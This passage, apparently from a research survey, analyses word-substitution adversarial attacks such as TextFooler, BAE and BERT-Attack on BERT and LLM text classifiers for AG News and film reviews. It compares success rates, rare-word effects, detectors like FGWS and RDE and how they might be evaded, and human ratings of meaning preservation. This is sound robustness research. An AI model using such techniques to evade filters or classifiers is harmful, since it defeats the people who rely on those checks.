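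Hauser and colleagues found the same contrast when they ran TextFooler on the training sets of AG News and Yelp, using only Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. Successful attacks replaced 24% of the words on AG News and 16% on Yelp. Only 11% of the successful attacks on AG News replaced one or two words, compared with 26% on Yelp.

BERT's relatively high 19.3% accuracy under attack on the fake news task is an average over two classes that are not equally easy to attack. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model take a real article for a fake one, but much harder to do the reverse.

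"Is BERT Really Robust?" reports that models with higher clean accuracy are generally harder to attack. BERT does beat both older networks under attack on all five datasets, but its clean accuracy on a dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack there. On Yelp, BERT has its second-highest clean accuracy and its lowest accuracy under attack.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports that TextFooler reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 10.3% on 500 IMDB reviews, close to the drop from 90.9% to 13.6% reported in 2019.

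### The same attack on randomly chosen words

Jin and colleagues repeated the attack without ranking the words, to measure how much the ranking contributes. They picked the words to replace at random, kept the share of replaced words at 22.0%, and let TextFooler choose each replacement as before. BERT labelled 80.8% of the AG News items correctly, compared with 12.5% when the attack used the ranking. On MR the same change raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 68.3%, and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, from 4.0% to 59.2%.

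The ranking therefore looks much more important here than in Li and colleagues' experiment on MultiNLI, where BERT-Attack removed most of BERT's accuracy even when it began with the least important words. This is probably because Li and colleagues let the attack replace more words when the order was bad, whereas Jin and colleagues held the share of words fixed. Random selection then uses up much of that share on words that have little to do with the topic. Jin and colleagues don't specify whether it could include stop words, which would waste even more of the share.

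The program still picks the most damaging replacement at each position, so 80.8% is a low estimate of BERT's accuracy when synonyms are chosen at random at this rate. Even so, the model lost only 13 points on AG News, compared with 18 on MR and 30 on SNLI. That fits the idea that news items contain more topic words than the model needs, so if the attack misses the important ones, the rest of the text is still enough for the prediction.

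### Four attacks on one BERT

Accuracy under attack is hard to compare across papers because the models and test items differ as well as the attacks. Hauser and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning one BERT on AG News and running four attacks on the same 1,000 test items. They did the same with a second BERT on Yelp.

The reported attack success rates are the share of attempted items whose prediction the attack changed. Accuracy under attack is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. For TextFooler on AG News, that is 94.57% × (1 − 0.8499), or about 14.2%. Accuracies calculated this way are approximate, because clean accuracy on the 1,000 sampled items may differ slightly from 94.57%.

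| Attack | Success rate on AG News | Approximate accuracy under attack on AG News | Success rate on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99% | 14.2% | 90.47% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 19.5% | 93.47% |
| PWWS | 64.95% | 33.1% | 92.23% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 81.1% | 31.50% |

The same classifier still labels between about 14% and about 81% of the same news items correctly, depending on the attack. BAE and BERT-Attack both take their candidates from a language model, yet accuracy is near the top of that range under BAE and near the bottom under BERT-Attack. Hauser and colleagues point out that the two attacks are otherwise similar, but that BAE demands much higher sentence similarity, requiring at least 0.936 in the version they used, against 0.2 for BERT-Attack. Accuracy is higher under BAE because it had far fewer texts to choose from, not because BERT was more robust.

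The ranking of the attacks also depends on the dataset. TextFooler was the most successful on AG News but only third on Yelp, where BERT-Attack came first. PWWS improved the most between AG News and Yelp, by 27 points, perhaps because WordNet has few synonyms for the names and technical nouns that identify a news topic.

Hauser and colleagues also ran TextFooler over the 120,000 AG News training items and collected 103,026 successful adversarial examples, a success rate of 86%. The rate on unseen items was 85%, so training on an item with its correct label gave BERT no visible protection against altered versions of that item.

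### The 2026 GAversary comparison

Singh and colleagues ran GAversary, BAE and A2T against BERT and the same two older architectures that Jin and colleagues had used.

| Target model | Clean accuracy | Under BAE | Under A2T | Under GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.14% | 81.55% | 82.86% | 73.17% |
| WordLSTM | 91.63% | 73.53% | 77.49% | 62.08% |
| WordCNN | 91.57% | 73.93% | 82.22% | 56.89% |

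These results look far more reassuring than those for TextFooler. Against BERT, BAE replaced 7.28% of the words on average (sentence similarity 0.93), A2T 7.70% (0.91) and GAversary 12.26% (0.88). TextFooler replaced 22.0%, with an average similarity of only 0.57.

The BAE result means that the attack changed 14.3% of BERT's correct predictions, almost the same as the 14.27% that Hauser and colleagues had measured on a different fine-tuned BERT. Both groups ran the attack through the TextAttack library. The outcome can be quite stable when the code and settings are the same, even though figures reported as "accuracy of BERT under attack" range from 12.5% to 82.86%.

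GAversary was the strongest of the three attacks on every model, but Singh and colleagues compared it only with two heavily constrained attacks. They didn't run TextFooler, PWWS or BERT-Attack, all of which did much more damage to BERT in the other studies. GAversary has fewer constraints than TextFooler, so stricter rules can't explain why it did less damage. Its weak point is probably its random choice of words. The search showed no improvement after 20 generations, and its adversarial examples changed about five words of an average item, while TextFooler's changed nine or ten. BERT's 73.17% accuracy under GAversary is therefore partly due to the search missing substitutions that would have worked.

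Singh and colleagues ran the same experiment on MR, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews. BERT's clean accuracy was 84.24%, and it fell to 36.49% under BAE, 59.76% under A2T and 19.51% under GAversary. Under BAE, BERT's accuracy was 45 points higher on AG News than on MR, but under TextFooler the two differed by only one point.

The modification rates suggest an explanation. If a news item has many words that support its topic, an attack must replace many of them. TextFooler can do so, but BAE and A2T usually run out of permitted changes first. News topics may therefore be well protected against an attacker who has to stay close to the original wording, but hardly at all against other attackers.

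### Why the number doesn't belong to the model alone

Success rates on AG News vary widely between attacks, but most attacks changed a larger share of WordCNN's correct predictions than of BERT's. TextFooler changed 87% of BERT's correct predictions and 98% of WordCNN's. For BAE the figures are 14% and 19%, and for GAversary 23% and 38%. A2T, however, changed 12.9% of BERT's and only 10.2% of WordCNN's. On that result alone, WordCNN, the older and simpler network, would seem slightly more robust.

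Altered text is also partly specific to the model it was made to fool. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that TextFooler had successfully altered to fool one classifier and tested the other classifiers on them. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the texts made for WordCNN and 87.9% of those made for WordLSTM. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.9%, so the texts that fooled WordCNN were hardly more difficult for BERT than ordinary ones, though the comparison is rough because the altered reviews are not a random sample. WordCNN correctly labelled 84.1% of the texts made for BERT. On SNLI, altered texts fooled other models more often, and BERT's accuracy on those made for other models fell to between 59% and 68%.

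On IMDB, most adversarial examples exploit something particular to the model the attacker queried, rather than bad wording that would confuse most classifiers. BERT's 12.5% on AG News is therefore its accuracy when TextFooler searches against that copy of BERT under those rules. It isn't a forecast of accuracy on a fixed batch of reworded news, or against an attacker who can't query the model.

### Newer encoders

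Later encoders have higher clean accuracy than BERT. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) used TextFooler to attack BERT and two later encoders on SST2, a set of film-review sentences, not on AG News. They argue for using whole test sets instead of small samples.

| Model | Clean accuracy on SST2 | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.54% | 6.59% |
| RoBERTa | 93.79% | 7.80% |
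| DeBERTa-v3 | 95.22% | 8.57% |

The newer models have higher accuracy both on clean text and under attack, but the gain under attack is only about two points, and the attack still changed more than nine in ten of the originally correct predictions. The gap was wider under TextBugger, an attack that also misspells words, with BERT's accuracy at 28.08% and DeBERTa-v3's at 39.65%. The benefit of a better encoder therefore depends on the attack as well. The exact figures can't be assumed to hold for AG News, because BAE's effect differs so much between film reviews and news, but they give little reason to expect a newer encoder to withstand TextFooler there.

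### Large language models

Wang and Lin left generative language models out of their main comparison. In preliminary tests, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-3.8B had lower clean accuracy than the encoders on some datasets, and Wang and Lin thought it would be misleading to report a low attack success rate for a model that classifies poorly even without an attack.

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) tested word substitution on AG News with two instruction-tuned models of seven to eight billion parameters. In one comparison, the strongest attack reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 59.8% to 35.96% and Mistral-7B's from 65.86% to 14.2%. This does not establish that Llama is more robust than BERT, even though 35.96% is nearly three times BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, because Llama's accuracy before the attack was more than 30 points lower than BERT's and the attackers had less information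 to work with.

Commercial chat models often return only text, without the probabilities that TextFooler uses to choose its swaps. Formento and colleagues prompt the model for its confidence instead. On AG News, their attack requests 20 guesses at the topic and then a confidence level for each, from "Lowest" to "Highest". It converts the levels into points and treats each topic's share of the points as its probability. It picks up to five words at random, tries replacing them with neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings, and keeps a swap if the estimated probability of the current topic falls. The unusual prompt may be one reason clean accuracy was so low, since Valdes Gonzalez got 88% to 91% from larger chat models with ordinary instructions.

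An attacker can also avoid querying the language model until the end. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepare altered texts on a group of other classifiers and then try them on the target. Their program replaces more words than its limit allows, undoes the replacements that contribute least, and selects the texts most likely to work on an unknown model. On AG News, this fooled a Llama model on 38.7% of the items. An item counts as a success if any of its selected texts works, so the test is easier for the attacker than Jin and colleagues' test, which transferred single texts between models. Still, the result shows that hiding a model's confidence scores doesn't fully protect it. Clean accuracy in this study was again below BERT's, at 82.4% for GPT-3.5.

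In *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024) directly compared BERT with Gemma, a larger language model from Google. In the largest difference they observed, attacks on Gemma were 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. Their four tasks differ from sorting news by topic, because the classifiers had to detect hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours, each as a yes-or-no decision. Some of the attacks also changed single characters as well as words.

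In one example, BERT-Attack replaced "Despite" with "Given" at the start of a political sentence. An LSTM classifier had detected propaganda in the original with 94.76% confidence, but it detected none after the change. The topic of a news item seldom depends on a word like that, so Gemma's disadvantage may be smaller, or absent, on AG News. The language models in all these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their results are weak evidence about current frontier models in either direction.

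## Why unfamiliar words change the prediction and the test set does not show it

Most of the words that TextFooler puts into AG News items appear rarely in BERT's fine-tuning data. The ordinary test set contains very few of them, and almost never several in one item, so clean accuracy can stay high no matter how badly the model handles them.

### From a new word to a new topic

When BERT's tokenizer splits a rare word into several pieces, each piece may also occur in unrelated words. Fine-tuning adjusts a token's input vector only when a training item contains that token. In two passes over the data, it can adjust the vector of a word that occurs 736 times about 1,470 times, but the vector of a word that occurs 18 times only 36 times. For the rare word, the model has to rely mostly on pretraining, which may place the word near others of similar meaning but doesn't teach the model which of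 the four topics the word suggests.

The 12 layers mix the new token's vector into all the others, so the summary vector $h$ moves too. Let $w_y$ and $w_k$ be the rows of the output table $W$ for the correct topic $y$ and a rival topic $k$. The margin between them is

$$m = z_y - z_k = (w_y - w_k)\cdot h$$

A swap that moves $h$ by $\delta$ changes the margin of topic $y$ over a rival topic $k$ by $(w_y - w_k)\cdot\delta$. The prediction changes once the margin over any rival falls below zero.

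The item in the softmax example has scores of 4 for Business and 1 for Science/Technology. If one swap changes these to 3.1 and 1.5, the margin falls from 3 to 1.6 and the probability of Business falls from 91% to 76%, but the prediction stays the same. If a second swap changes the scores to 2.2 and 2.4, the margin falls to −0.2 and the model predicts Science/Technology with a probability of only 49%.

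### Word counts on AG News

Hauser and colleagues counted how often the training set contains the words that four attacks removed and inserted. They also identified the topic for which each word makes up the largest share of the words in that topic's items.

| Attack | Median count, original words | Median count, replacements | Originals most frequent in the correct topic | Replacements most frequent in the correct topic |
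|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 67.31% | 24.63% |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 60.04% | 16.06% |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 65.92% | 22.91% |
| BAE | 617 | 4 | 52.66% | 9.31% |

With four topics, a word picked without regard to topic would be most frequent in the correct topic about a quarter of the time. TextFooler's replacements are near that level, as expected if the attack mainly removed evidence for the correct topic. The counts don't show whether it also added evidence for the topic the model chose instead. The lower shares for PWWS and BAE are harder to interpret, because a word that never occurs in the training set can't be most frequent in any topic, and BAE's median of 4 suggests that many of its words are absent from the set.

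Unlike the other attacks, BERT-Attack does not depend on rare words. Its median replacement occurs 344 times, so the model had many examples to learn from, yet the attack changed 79% of the predictions. On Yelp, its replacements were nearly as common as the originals (3,398 occurrences against 4,521), and it was the most successful of the four attacks. Hauser and colleagues suggest that its loose constraints let it use familiar words that strongly affect the prediction, while the other attacks must choose words closer to the originals and so depend on unfamiliar ones. BAE's replacements are the rarest, but its strict similarity rule kept it the least successful.

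An attack can succeed without using rare words. In all four attacks, the replacement words lack the original words' association with the correct topic. Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised if such swaps fooled a model that only counts words. BERT reads words in context, but it evidently still depends heavily on which words are present.

Other classifiers show a similar dependence. *Competency Problems* (2021) fed single words to models trained to judge how two sentences relate, and found that words linked to one class in the training data noticeably shifted the models' confidence. Some of these words, such as "for" and "to", have little meaning on their own.

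Hiding evidence from a classifier can be enough to change its prediction. In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) hid more and more of the tokens in AG News items from a RoBERTa classifier. Averaged over the whole run, from no tokens hidden to all of them, accuracy was about 84% when the order was random and 57% when it came from Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

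### Rarity and selection

Replacing a word with a much rarer synonym can do the classifier little harm. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) tests two simple attacks on RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews. Both attacks replace randomly chosen words, up to 20% of the text, with synonyms from WordNet. One also picks the synonym at random, while the other uses the synonym that most changes the model's confidence.

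On IMDB, the words that both attacks replaced occurred about 2,000 times on average in the training data, compared with about 30 times for the random synonyms and about 37 for the selected ones. These averages are geometric means calculated from the published average logarithms. Accuracy was 93.4% on clean text, 87.3% with random synonyms and 41.5% with selected ones. On SST-2, the random and selected synonyms had the same average frequency to the published precision, but accuracy was 87.2% with random synonyms and 68.9% with selected ones.

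Equally rare replacements can thus do very different amounts of damage. The experiment also explains part of the drop from 736 to 18. Attacks tend to replace common words, and most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself, so even random choice produces a large drop. When Mozes and colleagues restricted their attacks to replacements as frequent as the original words, the attacks became much weaker. But the attacks also had fewer candidates to choose from, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of rarity.

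Swaps chosen by an attacker are much more likely to change the prediction than random ones, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose an item has a margin of 3 and each possible swap shifts it by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. Ten random swaps partly cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{10} \approx 1.6$. If the shifts are normally distributed, the margin falls below zero only about 3% of the time. An attacker who can choose the most harmful of 20 candidates for each word lowers the margin by an average of 0.93 per swap, so four swaps are usually enough to push it below zero.

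Rare words probably matter because some of them shift the model's scores by a large amount. Fine-tuning does little to constrain how a rare word affects the scores, so the effect may vary more from case to case. This variation hardly matters for random swaps, whose average effect is small, but it gives a selective attacker more large shifts to choose from. This would explain why rare words are so common in successful attacks, even though most rare words are harmless and BERT-Attack can succeed without them.

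### Detecting attacks by word frequency

If an attack tends to insert rare words, a defender can try to replace them with common ones. Mozes and colleagues do this with a program called FGWS, short for frequency-guided word substitutions:

1. It selects every word in the text whose training-set frequency is below a threshold.
2. For each, it looks up the nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors and the synonyms in WordNet, and substitutes the most frequent candidate if that is more common than the word itself.
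3. It runs the classifier on the new text. If confidence in the originally predicted class has dropped by more than a set amount, it flags the text as an attack.

In one example, a film review calls a romantic comedy "smart" and "sweet", and RoBERTa classified the review as positive with 99.9% confidence. After PWWS replaced the two words with "impertinent" and "odoriferous", RoBERTa classified it as negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed both words back and restored the original confidence. On the IMDB reviews that Mozes and colleagues attacked with PWWS, FGWS raised accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%. It lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unaltered text by only 0.2 points for IMDB and 1.8 points for SST-2.

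The AG News results come from *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022), in which Yoo, Jang and colleagues compared FGWS with their own method, robust density estimation (RDE), on BERT. They set each detector so that it wrongly flagged 10% of normal items, then measured the share of successful attacks it caught. RDE uses the model's internal vectors. TF-adjusted is a version of TextFooler with stricter similarity rules.

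| Attack on AG News | Caught by FGWS | Caught by RDE | Caught by GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 95.8% | 75.7% |
| PWWS | 91.0% | 88.7% | 70.8% |
| BAE | 64.3% | 96.6% | 31.2% |
| TF-adjusted | 63.8% | 98.2% | 32.8% |

The last column uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, in this case GPT-2. Perplexity detects TextFooler and PWWS attacks fairly well but misses about two thirds of the attacks made under stricter rules, so most of those texts don't have especially high perplexity.

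Yoo and colleagues explain the weaker FGWS results on BAE and TF-adjusted by saying that the method relies on rare words and that these attacks are subtler. For BAE, this fits poorly with Hauser and colleagues' finding that its replacements have a median count of 4. A likelier reason is that FGWS looks for common words related to the inserted word, so it can undo an attack only if the inserted word is related to the one it replaced. If "senate" has replaced "passes", no synonym of "senate" restores the original. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found few true synonyms among the candidates that BERT proposes.

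### Detecting attacks by the summary vector

RDE looks at the effect of the swaps inside the classifier instead of at the words. It takes the 768 numbers that enter the final linear layer and reduces them to 100 with kernel PCA, a method that keeps the directions in which the training items vary most. For each topic $k$, it then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training items:

$$p(z \mid k) \propto \exp\left\{-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right\}$$

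Here $z$ is the reduced vector, $\mu_k$ is the centre of the topic's items, and $\Sigma_k$ describes how widely they spread in each direction. The fit excludes outlying training items so that they don't distort the estimate. RDE needs no examples of attacks. It flags a new text when $p$ is low, which means the text is in a region where few training items fall.

The detector's success is fairly direct evidence that the swaps move the summary vector away from where news items usually fall. Without the two refinements, a plain bell curve fitted to all 768 numbers caught only 70% to 78% of the attacks on AG News. Yoo and colleagues didn't test BERT-Attack, so it is still unknown whether common but misleading words also move the vector into a sparse region.

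The low densities have a competing explanation. An attack stops as soon as the prediction changes, which leaves the text's vector just across a boundary, and the space between topics may be sparse whatever words the text contains. Yoo and colleagues tested a stronger version of TextFooler that continues past the boundary towards the wrong class. On IMDB, RDE's AUC was 94.7% against this version and 97.7% against the ordinary attack. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random altered text a more suspicious score than a random normal one. Closeness to the boundary therefore seems to account for only a small part of the signal. An attacker with full access to the model could evade RDE, but only by producing texts that contain more grammatical errors and resemble the original less.

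A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high for a real news feed. If 100 of 10,000 items were altered, RDE would catch about 96 of them and wrongly flag 990 normal ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged items would actually be altered.

### What the test set contains

*Inside the Black Box* (2024) reports that a single academic news search engine, ComeToMyHead, gathered the articles behind AG News over about a year. Because the split is random, the training and test items share the same sources, period and vocabulary.

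The training and test sets come from the same pool, so words that are rare in one are rare in the other. The test set is about one sixteenth the size of the training set, so a word that occurs 18 times in training should occur about once in the test set. The median word that BAE inserts occurs four times in training and would appear in only one out of four test sets of this size. Even when a rare word does appear, it is a weak test of the classifier, because the journalist probably surrounded it with familiar words that make the topic clear. TextFooler replaces nine or ten words in an average item, and an ordinary news item will almost never contain that many of the rare words it inserts. A larger test set from the same pool would contain more rare words, but still in the contexts that journalists gave them.

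Clean accuracy uses only one wording of each item, so a model could in principle mislabel every other text and still get the same score. A clean accuracy of 94.6% is therefore compatible with any robust accuracy from 0% to 94.6%. Clean accuracy also does not measure how close the model came to a mistake, because an item counts as correct whether the winning topic has a probability of 51% or 99.9%.

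Testing random variations of the test items doesn't reliably reveal the failures, because they are often isolated. When Hauser and colleagues classified each text by the combined scores of eight randomly reworded copies, TextFooler's success rate against an ordinary BERT fell from 84.99% to 10.32%. Random rewording corrected about 88% of the successful attacks, so most of the altered texts must have had many neighbours that the model still classified correctly. TextFooler searched for these attacks using BERT alone, so the combined classifier might be easier to fool than the 10.32% figure suggests.

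### Duplicates, labels and source tags

A random split can also put near-copies of the same text in both the training and test sets. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) warns that this overlap lets a model do well on test items partly because it has seen something similar. The size of the effect is hard to estimate. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022), a model answered 84% of questions about news passages that had near-duplicates in its training data and 70% of questions about passages that did not. Each group had only 50 questions, so chance could explain the difference, and the questions don't come from AG News.

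*Data Quality Enhancement on the Basis of Diversity with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the AG News training set has many pairs of very similar items where at least one label is probably wrong, but it gives no rate. It also reports that a language model scored 95.70% when fine-tuned on about half of the training set, chosen for variety and with suspect items removed, and 95.38% when fine-tuned on all 120,000 items. Much of the training set therefore appears to be redundant.

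Some of the test labels are also wrong. For example, a story headed "Pricey Drug Trials Turn Up Few New Blockbusters", about the drug industry's trouble finding new medicines, is labeled World, while the model predicted Business. Such errors can distort attack results, because an attack that changed a classifier's prediction from World to Business would count as a success even though the new prediction was better.

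No reliable estimate of the label error rate in AG News seems to exist. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates an average of 3.3% across ten widely used test sets, but that average can't be applied to a particular dataset. *Find label errors with cleanlab*, a tutorial for the annotation tool Rubrix, uses AG News to demonstrate software that flags suspicious labels. Flags alone can't establish an error rate, since human checkers in the ten-dataset study confirmed only 54% of the flags there.

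Training and test items also share source tags. Many AG News items carry the name of a news agency, and Hou and Castanon list "Reuters", "AP" and "AFP" among the top-ranked tokens for several topics. Their lists also include "quot", left over from the HTML code for a quotation mark, and "ASHINGTON", a fragment of a dateline. The classifier may respond to the format of a news feed as well as to the subject of the item. However, a tag that ranks highly for several topics is of little use in distinguishing between them. The ranking also gives extra weight to tokens that are rare in Wikipedia, which favours the names of news agencies.

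Masking the source tags and measuring the change in accuracy would directly test whether clean accuracy depends on them. *FrenchNews-7* (2026) did this for a French news classifier and found no change, but its 199 articles contained only four tokens to mask. On AG News, the evidence shows only that the tags attract the model's attention.

### Rare wordings in ordinary use

Clean accuracy is the right measure of how often a classifier will be correct on text from the same sources and period as the test set, as long as nobody is choosing words to fool it, as TextFooler does. A newsroom sorting its own feeds could reasonably rely on it. The test set already contains rare words in roughly the proportion in which journalists use them, and BERT still classifies about 95% of items correctly. Hauser and colleagues' test with random synonyms supports this view, since BERT lost less than seven points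 even though the test changed far more words than normal variation in style would.

This defence depends on news vocabulary staying the same. The corpus behind AG News dates from 2005, two years before the first iPhone, so a word that is now routine in technology news may not occur in the training set. A test set from the same period can't reveal the problem. Testing on recent news items would show how the classifier handles new words as people use them, without requiring an attack.

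Average accuracy can also hide frequent errors on items by a small group of unusual writers. Suppose these writers produce 1% of the items and the model gets half of them wrong. Overall accuracy would fall by less than half a point, which is within the margin of error even for the full test set of 7,600 items. A separate score for that group would show the problem more clearly than accuracy under attack.

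If people have a reason to evade a filter, how often a wording occurs in ordinary news is irrelevant, because a sender can deliberately choose wording that the filter misclassifies.

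## Whether the replacement words keep the meaning

A changed prediction counts against a classifier only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Jin and colleagues argued that this is usually true of TextFooler's texts, and supported the claim by asking people to compare original and altered texts. But those texts were film reviews and sentence pairs, so the comparisons provide no direct evidence about AG News. TextFooler also had to replace a larger share of the words on AG News than on any of the review datasets. Later researchers asked more specific questions and got much less favourable answers.

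### What readers made of the altered texts

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected that earlier studies often asked people how similar two texts were. Two passages that differ by a few words look similar even if they mean different things, so this question makes an attack seem to preserve meaning better than it does. Morris and colleagues instead highlighted the changes and asked people whether they preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed that an acceptable attack should average at least 4.

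They ran TextFooler against BERT on reviews from IMDB, MR and Yelp, then collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful attacks per dataset. The average rating was 3.28, close to "not sure". The genetic attack, which they ran against an LSTM, averaged 2.70. On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most common answer for a text.

Some of the replacement words are not synonyms. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

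The attacks also introduced grammatical errors. LanguageTool, a rule-based checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of the TextFooler attacks. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "can't compares". Across 3,115 texts from the two attacks, errors of that type rose from 25 to 328. On MR, people shown a mixture of real and altered sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but they still mistook 43% of the altered sentences for real ones.

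### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search with stricter rules. It raises the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, measured with a BERT-based encoder instead of USE. It also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new error. Both thresholds come from further surveys in which people rated word pairs and whole passages at different levels of similarity.

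| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The ratings rose to roughly "agree", and most of the attacks stopped working. The five datasets do not include AG News, but tighter rules also sharply reduce TextFooler's success there.

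Some of the surviving attacks clearly preserve the original sentiment. One MR sentence advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. BERT classified it as negative, but when TFAdjusted replaced "film" with "films", the prediction changed to positive, even though the plural does not make the sentence favorable.

The limit on word similarity blocks the most attacks. On Yelp, removing it raised TFAdjusted's success rate from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the sentence-similarity limit raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar check only to 5.8%. But a strict enough threshold blocks good replacements too, so a filter can stop many attacks without being good at recognising bad replacements. Hauser and colleagues make this objection to the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98, which exclude many swaps that their own raters accepted.

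### Ratings of single swaps

Hauser and colleagues asked people about one replacement at a time, partly because people skim long texts. For each of four attacks, they showed 100 replacements, each highlighted in an 11-word fragment. Five people rated how much they agreed that the replacement preserved the fragment's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For another 100 replacements per attack, ten people saw only the original word and its replacement. A replacement passed if its average rating was above 5 (somewhat agree).

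| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Passed, words alone | Average rating in context | Passed in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its swaps passed in context, and its average rating was below 4, the neutral rating. PWWS did about as well as TextFooler when people saw the words alone, but much worse when they saw the surrounding text. This is consistent with PWWS often choosing synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word.

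BAE did worst, even though it has the strictest sentence-similarity rule of the four, because many words can fill a gap without meaning the same as the original word.

The wording of the instructions mattered here too. In a trial run, many workers agreed that "good" could replace "bad", apparently because both fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues added a warning about this to the instructions and hid test pairs among the real ones to catch careless workers.

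With 100 swaps per attack, the margin of error on TextFooler's 24% is about eight points either way. Hauser and colleagues also don't say how many of the rated swaps came from AG News and how many from Yelp.

### From single swaps to whole attacks

Most attacks replace several words, and a single bad replacement can spoil a text. Hauser and colleagues therefore call an attack valid only if every one of its swaps passes. Let $q$ be the share of swaps that pass and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that make exactly $i$ swaps, up to a maximum of $N$. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

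$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so an attack with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to 0.24 × 0.24, or 5.8%, with two swaps and to about three in a million with nine, a typical number on AG News. Weighting these chances by how often each number of swaps occurs, Hauser and colleagues estimate that around 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid. Their estimates are slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE.

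On AG News alone, the formula probably gives less than 4% for TextFooler. Only 11% of TextFooler's successful attacks on the training items changed one or two words. Even if all of those changed one word and all the others changed three, the formula would give 0.11 × 24% + 0.89 × 1.4%, or 3.9%. Most of the others actually changed far more than three.

The formula treats the swaps in an attack as independent, so knowing that one swap passed gives no information about the next. Hauser and colleagues accept that this assumption is false, but argue that it makes the estimate too generous. One reason they give is that readers who see several changes are less likely to accept the whole text, even if each change would pass on its own. This seems right, because small shifts in meaning can add up.

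Their other reason is less convincing. Every attack except PWWS picks the most similar candidate for the final swap, so that swap tends to be milder than the earlier ones. But in a one-swap attack, the only swap is the final one. If final swaps passed 40% of the time and earlier ones 22%, the average over nine swaps would be 24%. One-swap attacks would then be valid 40% of the time instead of 24%, and two-swap attacks 8.8% instead of 5.8%. Short attacks supply nearly all the valid cases, so this effect would make the estimate too low.

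Differences between articles could make it lower still. Some articles contain many words with close synonyms, while others are mostly names and technical terms. Suppose swaps pass 80% of the time in a fifth of the articles and 10% of the time in the rest. The overall pass rate is still 24%, but the results for longer attacks are very different.

| Number of swaps | Valid if every swap has the same 24% chance | Valid if articles differ as supposed |
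|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 10.3% |
| 9 | 0.0003% | 2.7% |

In the right-hand column, if an attack's first swap passes, the article is probably one of the easier ones, so the next swap is likely to pass too.

An opposite effect could make the estimate too high. An attack may succeed with one swap because that swap was drastic, as when BAE replaced "passes" with "senate". Short attacks would then have worse swaps than long ones. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to rate all the swaps from the same article, or the whole altered article, and Hauser and colleagues did neither.

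The 4% estimate is therefore rough and could easily be off by a factor of two or three. The broader claim that most of TextFooler's texts fail this test is much safer. If every attack made the same number of swaps, at most 24% of attacks could be valid, however the swaps depend on each other, because an attack can't be valid more often than its individual swaps are.

### How many replacements are synonyms

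Chiang and Lee used WordNet instead of human raters to check every replacement made in attacks on a BERT model for AG News. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion. WordNet lists "commend" under that sense, which makes it a matched-sense synonym, while "urge" appears under a different sense.

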